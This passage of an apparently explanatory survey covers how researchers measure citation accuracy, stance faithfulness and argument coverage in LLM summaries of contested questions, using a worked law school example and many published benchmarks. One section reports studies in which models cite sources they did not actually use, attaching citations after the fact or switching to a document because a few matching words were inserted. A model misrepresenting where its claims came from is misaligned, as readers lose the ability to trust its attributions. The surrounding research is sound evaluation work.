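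Later researchers have changed ALCE's scores in several ways. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines recall and precision in their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 10/13, or 77%, for the law school summary. A single number makes it easy to rank systems, but it doesn't show whether the problem is unsupported sentences or useless citations.

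*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) revises ALCE's scoring rules and scores the same outputs under both versions. For one GPT-3.5 system, precision is 39.5% under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under the revised ones, while recall barely changes. A published "citation precision" therefore means little unless the paper states which definition it uses.

### Partial support and missing conditions

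ALCE has no category for partial support. If one source supports half of a sentence and two others together support all of it, ALCE marks the first as irrelevant, though a reader might find it useful. Gao and colleagues point to a better rule, which Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang used with human raters. Under that rule, a citation that partly supports a sentence counts as correct if the citations together support the whole sentence and none does so alone. Gao and colleagues couldn't automate this in 2023 because ChatGPT was poor at recognising partial support.

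Evaluators now routinely ask models to choose among three labels. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores each pair of claim and cited source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. It reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support. If document 7 partly supports sentence B3, the law school summary has an average of (5 + 0 − 1)/7, or 0.57, and a full-support share of 5/7. The share is easier to interpret, because one fully supported pair and one unsupported pair have the same average as two partly supported pairs. Fan and colleagues test each source separately, so they also miss support that comes only from two sources together.

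DeepTRACE's published prompt allows the answers "full", "partial" and "none", but its support table has only yes and no, so the result can depend on how an evaluator converts "partial". If document 7's partial support counts as a yes, accuracy rises from 71% to 86% and the summary no longer has any unsupported statements.

Counting sentence B3 as supported would be a mistake. Document 7 argues that law school is a bad investment for people who borrow the full price to attend a low-ranked school, and B3 drops that condition, which is what makes the argument plausible. A claim about those borrowers doesn't entail a claim about everyone, however similar the two look. In many disputes the condition is most of the author's point, so evaluators should count a missing condition as a failed citation, or at least report such cases separately.

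### CompareDR's rules for verification

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, has unusually detailed rules for these cases. It checks only claims that could affect its judgement of a report, so it doesn't produce an accuracy figure for all citations. But its instructions to the verifier would also work in a check of every citation.

The verifier has to keep a claim's conditions, dates, scale and denominators when comparing it with a source. A source that supports one component of a claim gets "partial". Sources can support a claim together, but the verifier may not fill in a missing step. In the example of pay and tuition, figures from different decades would not be enough, even if the conclusion seemed likely.

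The verifier also judges the citation separately from the fact. It uses only the cited source to judge the citation, but it can use other sources to judge the fact. If the cited source doesn't settle the fact, the system may search for more evidence, but this doesn't change its verdict on the citation. An evaluator who found a good article on legal jobs in recessions would therefore have evidence for sentence A3, but the citation of document 3 would still be wrong.

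One of their cases shows why it helps to keep these verdicts separate. A Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described a spinning cone column and its operating temperatures, and cited a study of a different technology, GoLo. The study was real and on the right subject, but the process it described has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. After the check, the report's score on one evidence criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

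The verifier doesn't always follow the rules. Wu and colleagues found cases where it confused publication years, and others where a source that wouldn't open led to a lower score, which the instructions were meant to prevent. The checks also didn't change how often the system agreed with people about which of two reports was better. Anyone who adopts these rules should still read a sample of the verdicts, especially those on pages that failed to load.

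### Pages that won't open

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the pages in their audit because the pages were paywalled or no longer available. They excluded these pages from every calculation that needed the text, noting that users probably couldn't read them either.

Leaving out pages that can't be read can raise or lower the score. If document 4 were behind a paywall, the accuracy of the law school summary would fall from 5/7 to 4/6. If document 3 were unavailable, it would rise to 5/6, because one of the bad citations would no longer be counted. Reporting a range is safer, with all unreadable citations counted first as wrong and then as right. With document 4 missing, the range is 57% to 71%.

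The missing pages may also come mostly from one side, because newspapers and journals often charge for access, while campaign groups want everyone to read their pages. Evaluators should report how many pages failed to open on each side. They should also save a copy of each page when the system produces its answer, since the page may change before somebody checks it.

### Sources that report someone else's view

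Opinion pieces often state an opponent's argument before rejecting it. An article favourable to law school might contain the line "Critics call law school a bad investment for everyone". A judge could reasonably find that this line supports sentence B3, which is also about what critics think. The summary would then have no unsupported statements, even though none of the critics in the ten documents holds that view.

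The judge therefore has to distinguish what a source asserts from what it reports. The line above is not evidence that law school is a bad investment, and is only second-hand evidence that critics think so. When a sentence attributes a view to someone, the judge should look for a document written by a person who holds that view, and mark any other support as second-hand. Similarly, a news article about a study supports the sentence "a study found that most graduates repay their loans", but the study itself is the better source for the finding.

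### Correct citations to sources the model didn't use

All these tests check whether a reader can find support for a sentence in the cited document, but not whether the model used that document to write the sentence.

The support table can't settle this either. Some researchers use post-hoc attribution, which takes a finished sentence and looks for the documents it could have come from. In the example, this method would credit the summary with using seven of the ten documents, including documents 8 and 9, although the summary contains none of their criticism. Balepur and colleagues reject the method for this reason and use the summary's own citations, which they regard as better evidence of what a model draws on.

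But models can also add those citations after the answer is written, and the result may look just as good. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any documents and then matched each sentence to the most similar passage. Recall on one dataset was only 26.7%, because many sentences were correct but resembled none of the passages. Newer methods do much better when the answer is based on documents. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a small specialised model added citations to finished answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Its F1 was 59.8%, compared with 59.7% for Llama's own citations, so an evaluator could not tell from F1 alone which citations were added later.

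To test whether models choose citations by matching words, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase for which Command R+ had cited a source, added it to another document and asked the question again. A model that relies on the content of its sources should not switch to a document just because it contains a few matching words. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time when that document was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 12% of the time when it was random.

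In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman TV episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, even though the article was still available.

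They also added a control that the earlier test lacked, measuring how often the model cites the same document without the added phrase. This matters most when the first answer already cites the document for something else. The model cited such documents somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the phrase and 100% of the time without it, so the high rate is not evidence that the phrase caused the citations.

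For relevant documents that the first answer hadn't cited, the control rate was zero. Adding the phrase to these documents led the model to cite them for about one sentence in seven on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, one in eleven on a third, and 3% on a set based on web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57% for Command R+, because Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and counted all answers, including those that didn't repeat the phrase.

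They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search, using rewards for correct answers. None did measurably better on this test than the original, although the experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the results. Once the words are in the document, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Both experiments also used factual questions and models well behind the current best, so they don't show how often this happens in summaries of contested questions today.

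Evaluators can test whether the model needs a document to make a claim by removing the document and generating the summary again. Sentence A3 is a good choice because only document 1 supports it. If the claim about recessions keeps appearing without document 1, the model doesn't need that document to make it. Sentence A1 would be a poor choice because three other documents support the same claim.

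A reader who wants to verify a sentence only needs the cited document to support it. The removal test matters more to someone who wants the summary to reflect the documents supplied. A model that learned mostly favourable arguments about law school in training could repeat them and find a supporting citation for each, whatever else the ten documents contained.

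## Checking whether each view is reported as its holders put it

Sentence B3 in the law school summary fails the citation check because no document supports it, but many misreported views would pass. The check compares a claim with a source, while someone reading about a dispute also needs to know who makes the claim, how firmly, how many others agree and what the author concludes from it.

### Errors that a citation check can miss

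Suppose the law school summary contained these sentences instead.

| Error | In the documents | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A view given to the wrong side | Document 9, which opposes law school, states that lawyers earn more | "Supporters point to lawyers' higher earnings", citing document 9 |
| A hedged claim made firm | Document 10 suggests that software may reduce demand for junior lawyers | "Software is reducing demand for junior lawyers", citing document 10 |
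| A minority view presented as common | Only document 10 mentions stress | "Critics worry about the stress of legal work", citing document 10 |
| An argument cut off from its conclusion | Document 8 states that scholarships lower the price, then argues that those who need them rarely get them | "Scholarships lower the price for many students", citing document 8 |
| Disagreement smoothed into agreement | Documents 2 and 7 disagree about whether the cost is worth paying | "Commentators agree that cost matters", citing documents 2 and 7 |

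A strict judge should reject the sentence about software. The others could easily pass, because each cited document contains the sentence's fact or topic.

A summary can also broaden a claim in small steps. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes three: dropping a quantifier, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice. "Most of the graduates we surveyed had repaid their loans" might become "law graduates repay their loans" and then "students should not fear borrowing". The past tense matters because it ties the result to one sample. The evidence sometimes justifies the broader claim, so not every such change is an error.

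Errors of this kind are common even in easy material. For *DIAL-SUMMER*, annotators read 192 summaries by Llama 3.3 70B of chats between a person and an AI assistant, and found that 20.8% presented a speaker's statement as fact. Most types of error affected only one sentence per summary on average, so a score averaged over sentences can be high even when the summary misreports one side's main argument.

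### Detecting added and dropped arguments

An early approach was to look for whole arguments that a model had added or left out. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, gave a Google model one to three arguments per side from ProCon and had it write a neutral answer. They then compared three detectors:

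- Word overlap (ROUGE-1) measures how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied arguments, and the reverse.
- Salience uses the model's internal gradients to estimate how much each supplied word influenced each word of the answer.
- The classifier is a 62-billion-parameter language model that they tuned on about 500 examples to recognise errors.

They created training errors for the classifier by editing the supplied list of arguments and leaving the answers unchanged. Removing an argument that a correct answer includes makes that argument count as invented, and adding one that the answer lacks makes it count as an omission.

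The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. Each is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The "ambiguous" errors include arguments with a part missing, pros presented as cons, and small changes of meaning such as "consensus" becoming "unanimity".

| Detector | Whole argument added | Whole argument dropped | Ambiguous, scored as additions | Ambiguous, scored as omissions |
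|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.840 | 0.795 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| Salience | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Classifier | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.851 | 0.756 |

The classifier was best at finding whole arguments but lost much of its advantage on ambiguous errors, which matter most here. The missing condition in sentence B3 would be one of them. Chang and colleagues caution that this group was a catch-all and that annotators often disagreed about it. The classifier's score for ambiguous omissions fell from 0.756 to 0.640 when it was trained on real errors as well as artificial ones.

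Word overlap takes almost no compute, but it did well partly because the model copied much of its wording. When the researchers paraphrased the supplied arguments, word overlap's score for additions on artificial errors fell from 0.772 to 0.680. Salience requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial products. The classifier requires a large model and labelled examples. The models are all several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method for creating training errors is still useful.

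### What PoliSum found about left and right

Deas and McKeown set a harder test, in which a model had to tell two camps apart before summarising them. For each PoliSum topic, they mixed about ten passages of left- and right-wing commentary, then prompted the model for a one-sentence summary of each side's view. They alternated the sides and ran each test twice, starting once with the left and once with the right. The 11 models were BART, T5, Flan-T5, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B, two sizes of Vicuna, three versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

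They did not count how many summaries included the wrong side's views, but two indirect measures give some idea. The first was AlignScore, a model that rates from 0 to 100 how well a text agrees with its source, here the intended side's passages. Sentences copied from the passages scored about 97. The models' summaries averaged between 12 and 42 on the left's views and 15 and 54 on the right's.

Those averages look terrible, but they probably exaggerate the problem. One pair of summaries described reactions to Attorney General William Barr's testimony on the Mueller report. Deas and McKeown saw no noticeable error in either, yet the left's summary scored 0.8 and the right's 94.4. They suspect that such metrics have political biases of their own. (On summaries with planted errors, Ri and colleagues later found AlignScore a fairly good guide, and PoliSum's other faithfulness metric, SummaC,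 no guide at all.)

The second measure was how much of a summary's wording came from each side's passages. The larger models took significantly more wording from the side they were meant to summarise. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral took about equally from both, while BART took more from right-wing passages whichever side it was summarising. By this measure, it was mainly the weaker models that confused the sides. But because the measure only tracks wording, it would miss a summary that used the left's words while reversing its argument.

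PoliSum's most useful contribution is to break a view into five parts. Deas and McKeown illustrate this with the sentence "The right generally praises McConnell, arguing that he effectively advanced conservative priorities."

- The object is McConnell.
- The stance is favourable.
- The intensity is in the choice of "praises" over, say, "supports".
- The consensus is in "generally", which tells the reader that most of the right agrees.
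- The reasoning is everything after "arguing".

The consensus rating covers minority views presented as common, and the reasoning rating covers arguments that the summary has garbled or made up. The political science students rated all five parts, and GPT-4o scored highest on every one. It beat the newsletter's own summaries by 3.2 to 2.9 on consensus and 2.9 to 1.8 on reasoning, though the newsletter's summaries were half as long and so had less room for reasons. Such ratings require people who know the politics, and Deas and McKeown had no automatic substitute for the consensus and reasoning ratings.

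They also examined what made a model use one passage rather than another. Position had the clearest effect. Every model took most from the first passage and generally less from each one after it, though this bias was mildest in GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models also used slightly more of the distinctive wording of longer passages. They took least from passages with either very few or very many emotive words, although the researchers had predicted that models would favour heated passages. The newsletter's summaries showed the same pattern more weakly.

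A summary that relies on a few passages can report an argument without its conclusion. On Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, the newsletter's summary was that the right applauds it. Mistral wrote that Republicans had broken no norms, which is one of the right's arguments but doesn't tell a reader what the right thought of the confirmation.

Ri and colleagues later found ways to improve such summaries, using PoliSum's articles and Llama 3.1 8B. Having copies of the model debate each other, or having it revise its own draft, helped only a little. Generating nine summaries and keeping the one that an automatic judge scored highest worked better, and training the model on the judge's preferences improved faithfulness further. Their faithfulness score, the share of included key points that belong to the intended side, also suits the law school summary. All five points for law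 school belong to its supporters, so that side scores 5/5. None of the critics makes the single point attributed to them, so their side scores 0/1. A combined score of 5/6 would hide that the summary misreports only the critics, so evaluators should calculate the score separately for each side.

There is still no established benchmark for testing whether summaries preserve each side's stance, according to *AutoJourn* (2026), which presents a news system that writes "agree", "disagree" and merged summaries.

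### Checking one speaker at a time

Comparing a whole summary with a whole debate can miss a complete reversal of who thinks what. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, show this with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo would rather buy pastries. They scored four summaries with BERTScore, which compares texts by how similar their words are in meaning, given the context.

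| Summary | Whole debate | One speaker at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The summary that reverses two people's opinions scores higher than the fair paraphrase when each is compared with the whole debate. The remedy is to have a model extract everything that the summary attributes to one speaker, compare this with that person's speech, and repeat for the others. The reversed summary then scores lowest, but only 0.06 below the paraphrase, so the method is better suited to comparing averages over many debates than to judging a single summary.

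The extraction step seems reliable. Three experts checked it for 30 speakers and judged 96% of the extractions accurate and complete. The method needs one model call per speaker, so Cunningham and colleagues used a fairly small open model. It also needs a summary that names its speakers. If a summary only mentions "critics", an evaluator could instead compare what it attributes to each cited document with that document.

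They applied the method to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates, which also gives newer evidence on how a speech's position affects its coverage. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while two small open models favoured late speakers and often left out those in the middle. GPT-5 had only a slight bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the bias. Summarising each speech first, then combining the speeches' issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately, reduced it substantially.

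### Comparing the structure of the arguments

A summary can name every speaker correctly and still lose track of which arguments answer which. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, compare the structure of a debate with that of its summary:

1. Take each numbered provision of the proposal under debate as a starting point.
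2. Have a model compare pairs of statements from the debate and label each pair as support, attack or no relation. Speakers can respond only to earlier statements.
3. Do the same with the sentences of the summary, without the restriction on order.
4. Align the two structures at the provisions, which are the same in both.
5. Calculate how strongly each provision stands in the debate and in the summary, and compare the results.

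Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5 and each argument with 0.2. Supporters raise the strength and attackers lower it. In the simplest case, where n arguments on one side bear directly on the provision and nobody answers them, their combined force is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (force of supporters − force of attackers).

Treat "Law school is worth it" as the provision, and count each document and each summary sentence as one argument. Six documents support it and four attack it, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.738 − 0.590), or 0.57. In the summary, with five sentences for and one against, it is 0.74. The five measures then give:

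| Measure | What it asks | Law school example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument relevance | What share of arguments connects to a provision? | 1.00 in both |
| Pro-con ratio | What share of the connected arguments is favourable? | 0.60 in the documents, 0.83 in the summary |
| Acceptability | For what share of provisions does the summary agree with the debate on whether they survive every attack? | 1.00 (in both, nobody answers the critics) |
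| Balance consistency | What share of provisions stays on the same side of 0.5? | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of strength | What share of provisions keeps its strength to within 0.1? | 0.00 |

The method detects when opposition is missing from a summary, and it can show which provision that opposition was directed at. But it counts sentence B3 as one attack, just as it would count an accurate version. Cunningham and colleagues leave matching individual arguments to future work, so the method can't yet show whether a summary has distorted an argument.

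They tried it on summaries of two debates by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku:

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet / Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet / Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Entailment | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.56 |
| Argument relevance | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Pro-con ratio (debates: 0.53 and 0.50) | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.65 |
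| Acceptability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Balance consistency | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Accuracy of strength | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.00 |

Sonnet's and Haiku's summaries have nearly the same BERTScores, and Haiku's scores higher on entailment in the first debate. Sonnet's do better throughout on the pro-con ratio and the two strength measures. Acceptability is perfect only because no provision survived every attack in any version. The provision that the EU's Better Regulation programme should continue had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, which kept three supporting arguments and only one attack.

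The low scores for strength may partly reflect the formula. When many arguments bear on a provision, the force of both sides approaches 1 and the strength returns to about 0.5, even if one side has far more arguments. With 80 arguments for and 20 against, the strength is 0.51. A ten-sentence summary with the same split, eight to two, gets 0.74 and so fails the accuracy test. The debates contained 107 to 198 arguments, so the same thing could have happened there. The pro-con ratio doesn't have this problem, and Sonnet's summaries nearly matched the debates on it. The ratio therefore deserves more weight when this method is used.

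The labels are another weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5, which built the structures, labelled 68% of test pairs correctly. Human annotators agreed with each other on only 76.6%, so the correct labels are themselves uncertain. Comparing every pair is also expensive, as a debate with 198 arguments has about 19,500 pairs. The study covered only two debates and didn't test whether readers agree with the scores, so its results illustrate the method but are not enough to judge the models.

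### Merging opinions before writing

Smoothing often happens when a model has to reconcile many opinions and write them up at the same time. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the two tasks. They used short reviews of 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews per film. One model recorded each review's opinion, positive or negative, on seven aspects such as plot, pacing and performances. An algorithm then chose the combination of opinions that had the least total disagreement with the reviews. A language model wrote one sentence per aspect from the result, then turned the sentences into a paragraph.

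To score the summaries, they gave GPT-4.1 a rubric. The judge first lists 8 to 20 distinct opinions in the reviews, noting the aspect, stance, strength, reason and how common each opinion is. It marks each one as covered, distorted or missing, and looks for unsupported opinions in the summary. It then gives marks out of ten on five criteria:

- coverage of the main and the contested opinions
- stance, meaning that positive, negative and mixed opinions stay as they were
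- contrast, meaning that the summary makes disagreements between reviewers explicit
- prevalence, meaning that it conveys how common each opinion is
- groundedness, meaning that the reviews support every claim.

In each cell below, the first score is for a model that combined all the reviews itself and the second for the same model writing from merged opinions.

| Model | Coverage | Stance | Contrast | Prevalence | Groundedness |
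|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 / 6.9 | 7.1 / 7.6 | 6.7 / 5.1 | 6.8 / 6.2 | 8.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.2 / 7.1 | 7.3 / 7.2 | 6.4 / 6.7 | 6.7 / 6.9 | 8.7 / 8.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.1 / 7.0 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 6.9 / 6.8 | 8.2 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 / 7.2 | 3.8 / 7.2 | 3.3 / 6.8 | 3.5 / 7.0 | 5.0 / 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 / 6.9 | 1.5 / 6.9 | 1.2 / 6.4 | 1.3 / 6.6 | 2.2 / 7.9 |

Merging greatly improved the Llama models' scores, made little difference to Qwen's, and lowered GPT-5's contrast score by a point and a half. The Llama models' low starting scores reflect more than smoothing, since in the published example both responded to the reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary. BERTScore, which here compared each summary with the film's official critics' consensus, stayed between 0.80 and 0.87 for every model and method, so it didn't detect even these failures.

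A more basic problem with the merging is that adding up disagreements gives the same result as a majority vote when each aspect has only two possible opinions. Aghaebe and colleagues present the merging as an alternative to majority voting. Suppose six law school documents are positive about cost and four are negative. Choosing "positive" produces four disagreements and choosing "negative" produces six, so the algorithm chooses "positive" and drops the four negative opinions. A tie can produce a mixed result, but the published prompt for turning opinions into sentences accepts only 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The method can therefore report that a film has good acting and a weak plot, but not that critics disagreed about the acting.

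The judge may not detect whether a contrast is between reviewers. A sentence that praises the acting and criticises the plot may not reflect any disagreement between them. The researchers read summaries of 50 films and found that their own impressions matched the scores, but they had chosen films on which the judge's scores diverged, and they did not collect independent ratings. The experiments took about 13 days on one A100 graphics processor and cost around $600 in OpenAI fees. They all used film reviews averaging 21 words, which are much easier to reduce to a set of opinions than an article on law school.

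The rubric is useful without the merging because it directly covers smoothed-over disagreement and how common each view is. An evaluator could make it stricter by requiring the judge to quote two sources that disagree on the same point before giving any marks for contrast.

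## Measuring how much of the source material is covered

Even if every sentence in the law school summary were accurate, a reader would miss most of the critics' case because the summary omits it. Evaluators can measure such omissions by counting the documents a summary cites, which is much easier, or the arguments it contains, which are what readers need.

### Document coverage

Balepur and colleagues measure document coverage, the share of the supplied documents that a text cites. They calculate it for the whole summary and for each topic paragraph, because a summary can cite every document somewhere and still base each topic on one or two of them.

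The law school summary cites documents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, so its coverage is 5/10, or 0.5. Paragraph A cites documents 1, 2 and 3, and paragraph B cites documents 2, 4 and 7, so each has a coverage of 0.3. Citing the same document again does not increase coverage.

Removing the two bad citations, to documents 3 and 7, lowers the summary's coverage to 0.3 and each paragraph's to 0.2. Balepur and colleagues count bad citations, which makes little difference when nearly all citations are accurate, but evaluators of systems that cite less accurately should remove bad citations before calculating coverage.

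The denominator of the paragraph score includes all ten documents, even those that don't cover the paragraph's topic, so even an excellent paragraph may score well below 1. Both scores also depend on the number of topics. On DebateQFS, all ten systems cited more of the documents overall when they wrote five paragraphs instead of three, but fewer in each paragraph. Scores are therefore comparable only between summaries with the same number of topics.

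### Citations or post-hoc attribution

Post-hoc attribution would raise the law school summary's coverage from 0.5 to 0.7, and sentence A1 alone would count as covering four documents. Balepur and colleagues count citations instead because a model could otherwise write from a single source and get credit for every other source that makes the same points.

A different post-hoc count avoids this problem. In *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022) measure how many documents are needed to account for a summary's content. In the law school summary, documents 1, 2 and 4 account for all five supported sentences, so the count is three. Wolhandler and colleagues found that in some popular datasets, one document often accounted for an entire summary. A system could therefore do well on those datasets without combining sources.

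Citations can also mislead, because a model can add unnecessary ones. If sentence A1 also cited documents 5 and 9, the summary's coverage would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 even though its text hadn't changed. An accuracy check wouldn't catch this, because both documents support the sentence. Under the rating instructions in *CiteEval* (2025), a rater would delete such citations as redundant, since the others already provide enough evidence.

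Balepur and colleagues told models to "use as many documents as possible", which encourages citing more of them. Each paragraph had to be three sentences long, but a sentence can include any number of citations, and their best system cited about six documents per paragraph.

A cited document may also contribute very little. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) compares the number of pages that three search products cite with each page's influence on the answer. Its influence score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how often the answer refers to the page, how early the first reference comes, how many paragraphs refer to the page and how much wording the page shares with the answer.

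| Product | Pages cited per answer | Average influence of a page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.27 |
| Google | 12.1 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.06 |

Some of this gap arises because more pages have to share one answer. But a single reference is worth 0.067 under the formula, which is more than the average page scored on Google or Perplexity. Either many of their pages had no reference in the text, or the scoring failed to detect it. The score also relies heavily on shared wording, so it underrates a page whose argument the answer paraphrases. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found a similar contrast, classing 22.3% of citations by the Doubao search engine as deep, compared with 7.8% of those by Tencent's Yuanbao.

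Drawing on more documents can reduce the number of distinct facts in an outline. Balepur and colleagues' system normally selects the documents relevant to each topic before writing its outline. When they made it consult every document on every topic, the share of ConflictingQA documents in each part of the outline rose from 79.1% to 84.8%, but the number of distinct facts fell slightly, from 30.3 to 29.8.

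Document coverage is still a useful first check. If a summary ignores half of its source documents, someone should check what they say. A high score is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

### From documents to arguments

To count arguments, an evaluator first needs a list of key points. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make this list.

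Some systems pick candidates first. One of them, BarH, scores every argument for quality and keeps as candidates the short, single-sentence ones that score well. A second model, the match scorer, then assigns each of the other arguments to the candidate it fits best. BarH ranks the candidates by their number of matches and removes any that are too similar to a higher-ranked one.

Other systems group the arguments first. The match scorer compares the arguments with one another, an algorithm merges groups until no two are similar enough to combine, and a language model writes one key point for each group. Altemeyer and colleagues run both kinds of system separately for each side, so a supporter's point about cost can't merge with a critic's.

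In the law school example, the ten documents make 18 arguments between them, which merge into eleven key points.

| Key point | Documents | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers earn more | 1, 4, 5, 9 | Yes |
| The degree opens other jobs | 2, 6 | Yes |
| Demand holds up in recessions | 1 | Yes |
| Scholarships lower the price | 2, 5, 8 | Yes |
| Most graduates repay their loans | 4, 6 | Yes |
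| Law school trains the mind | 3 | No |
| It is a bad investment for those who borrow the full price to attend a low-ranked school | 7 | Misstated |
| Students who need scholarships rarely get them | 8 | No |
| Three years of study mean three years of lost pay | 9 | No |
| Software may reduce demand for junior lawyers | 10 | No |
| Legal work is stressful | 10 | No |

The summary covers five of the eleven key points, or 45%. If the evaluator counted repeated arguments separately instead of merging them, the summary would cover 12 of 18 arguments, or 67%. One sentence about earnings would get credit four times, while omitting the stress of legal work would count against the summary only once. A campaign could also increase an argument's weight by publishing it on more pages.

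Merging can remove too much detail. If the match scorer reduces document 7's argument to "law school is a bad investment", the key point loses its condition and sentence B3 counts as covering it. Someone should compare the merged list with the documents before scoring any summaries.

### Having a model count the key points

Altemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a reference list of key points and the list a system had produced, asked how many of the reference points the system had covered, and averaged the answers over ten runs. In a separate prompt, they asked how many distinct statements the system's list contained, because a system can improve its coverage by listing many versions of the same idea.

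Four annotators did the same counting for 126 lists. Their coverage scores correlated with one another at 0.70 on average. The next table compares the automatic methods with the annotators' average.

| Method | Correlation, all topics together | Correlation within one topic and side |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, recall | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| BarH's match scorer | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Count by GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.80 |

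The model's count is clearly the best of the three, though the test covered only three debate topics and the last two rows show each method at its best setting. However, a count alone doesn't identify the missing points, so the evaluator can't see whether they all come from one side. Asking the model to judge each key point separately solves this and makes its mistakes easier to find.

Altemeyer and colleagues rank systems by a score that gives coverage a weight of two-thirds and lack of repetition one-third. The law school summary has no repetition, so it would score 2/3 × 5/11 + 1/3 × 1, or 0.64, even though it omits or misstates most of the key points. Reporting the two parts separately is better.

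### Argument Representation Coverage

A key point can be partly covered. Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, deal with this by splitting arguments into smaller facts. Their method, Argument Representation Coverage, has four steps:

1. Start with the arguments that people consider important enough for a summary.
2. Have GPT-4o split each argument into simple facts, and discard any that the argument doesn't entail.
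3. Have a judge label each fact as supported by the summary, missing from it or misstated in it.
4. Score each argument by the share of its facts that the summary supports, then average over the arguments.

For example, one summary of a court ruling on a search warrant included one of three facts about the legal issue, one of three about the court's reasoning, and the whole conclusion, so its score is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or 0.56. The summary left out, among other facts, that the police were looking for weapons.

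Partial credit is risky when a missing fact is a condition of the claim. Document 7's argument might be split into "law school is a bad investment for some students", "they borrow the full price" and "they attend a low-ranked school". A lenient judge would find the first fact in sentence B3 and award a third of the credit, even though B3 makes a claim that document 7 doesn't.

Separating missing facts from misstated ones is useful because the remedies differ, but the judge doesn't distinguish them consistently. In one published example, the summary leaves out a comparison with earlier work, and the judge labels the fact as misstated. In another, the summary leaves out a comparison of costs, and the judge labels the fact as missing.

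Elaraby and Litman scored summaries by eight open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, of Canadian legal opinions and computer graphics articles. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results were:

| | 100 legal opinions | 40 graphics articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Best model | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Weakest model | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The large gap on legal opinions is partly a result of how coverage was measured. In the search warrant example, the important arguments are the sentences of the human summary itself, so that summary was almost certain to cover them. For the graphics articles, annotators had rated the importance of sentences in the source, and the best model came close to the human summaries.

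Omissions were far more common than misstatements. The best model on legal opinions omitted 35.7% of the facts and misstated 2.0%. Misstatements may be more frequent on contested questions, where a model has to track which author holds which view. The models also covered courts' conclusions better than the issues or the reasons. If a summary of a debate had the same tendency, readers would learn each side's position but not the reasons for it.

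Telling models to focus on the key arguments did not reliably help. When Elaraby and Litman tried this with four of the models, two improved slightly on legal opinions, but all four got worse on the graphics articles.

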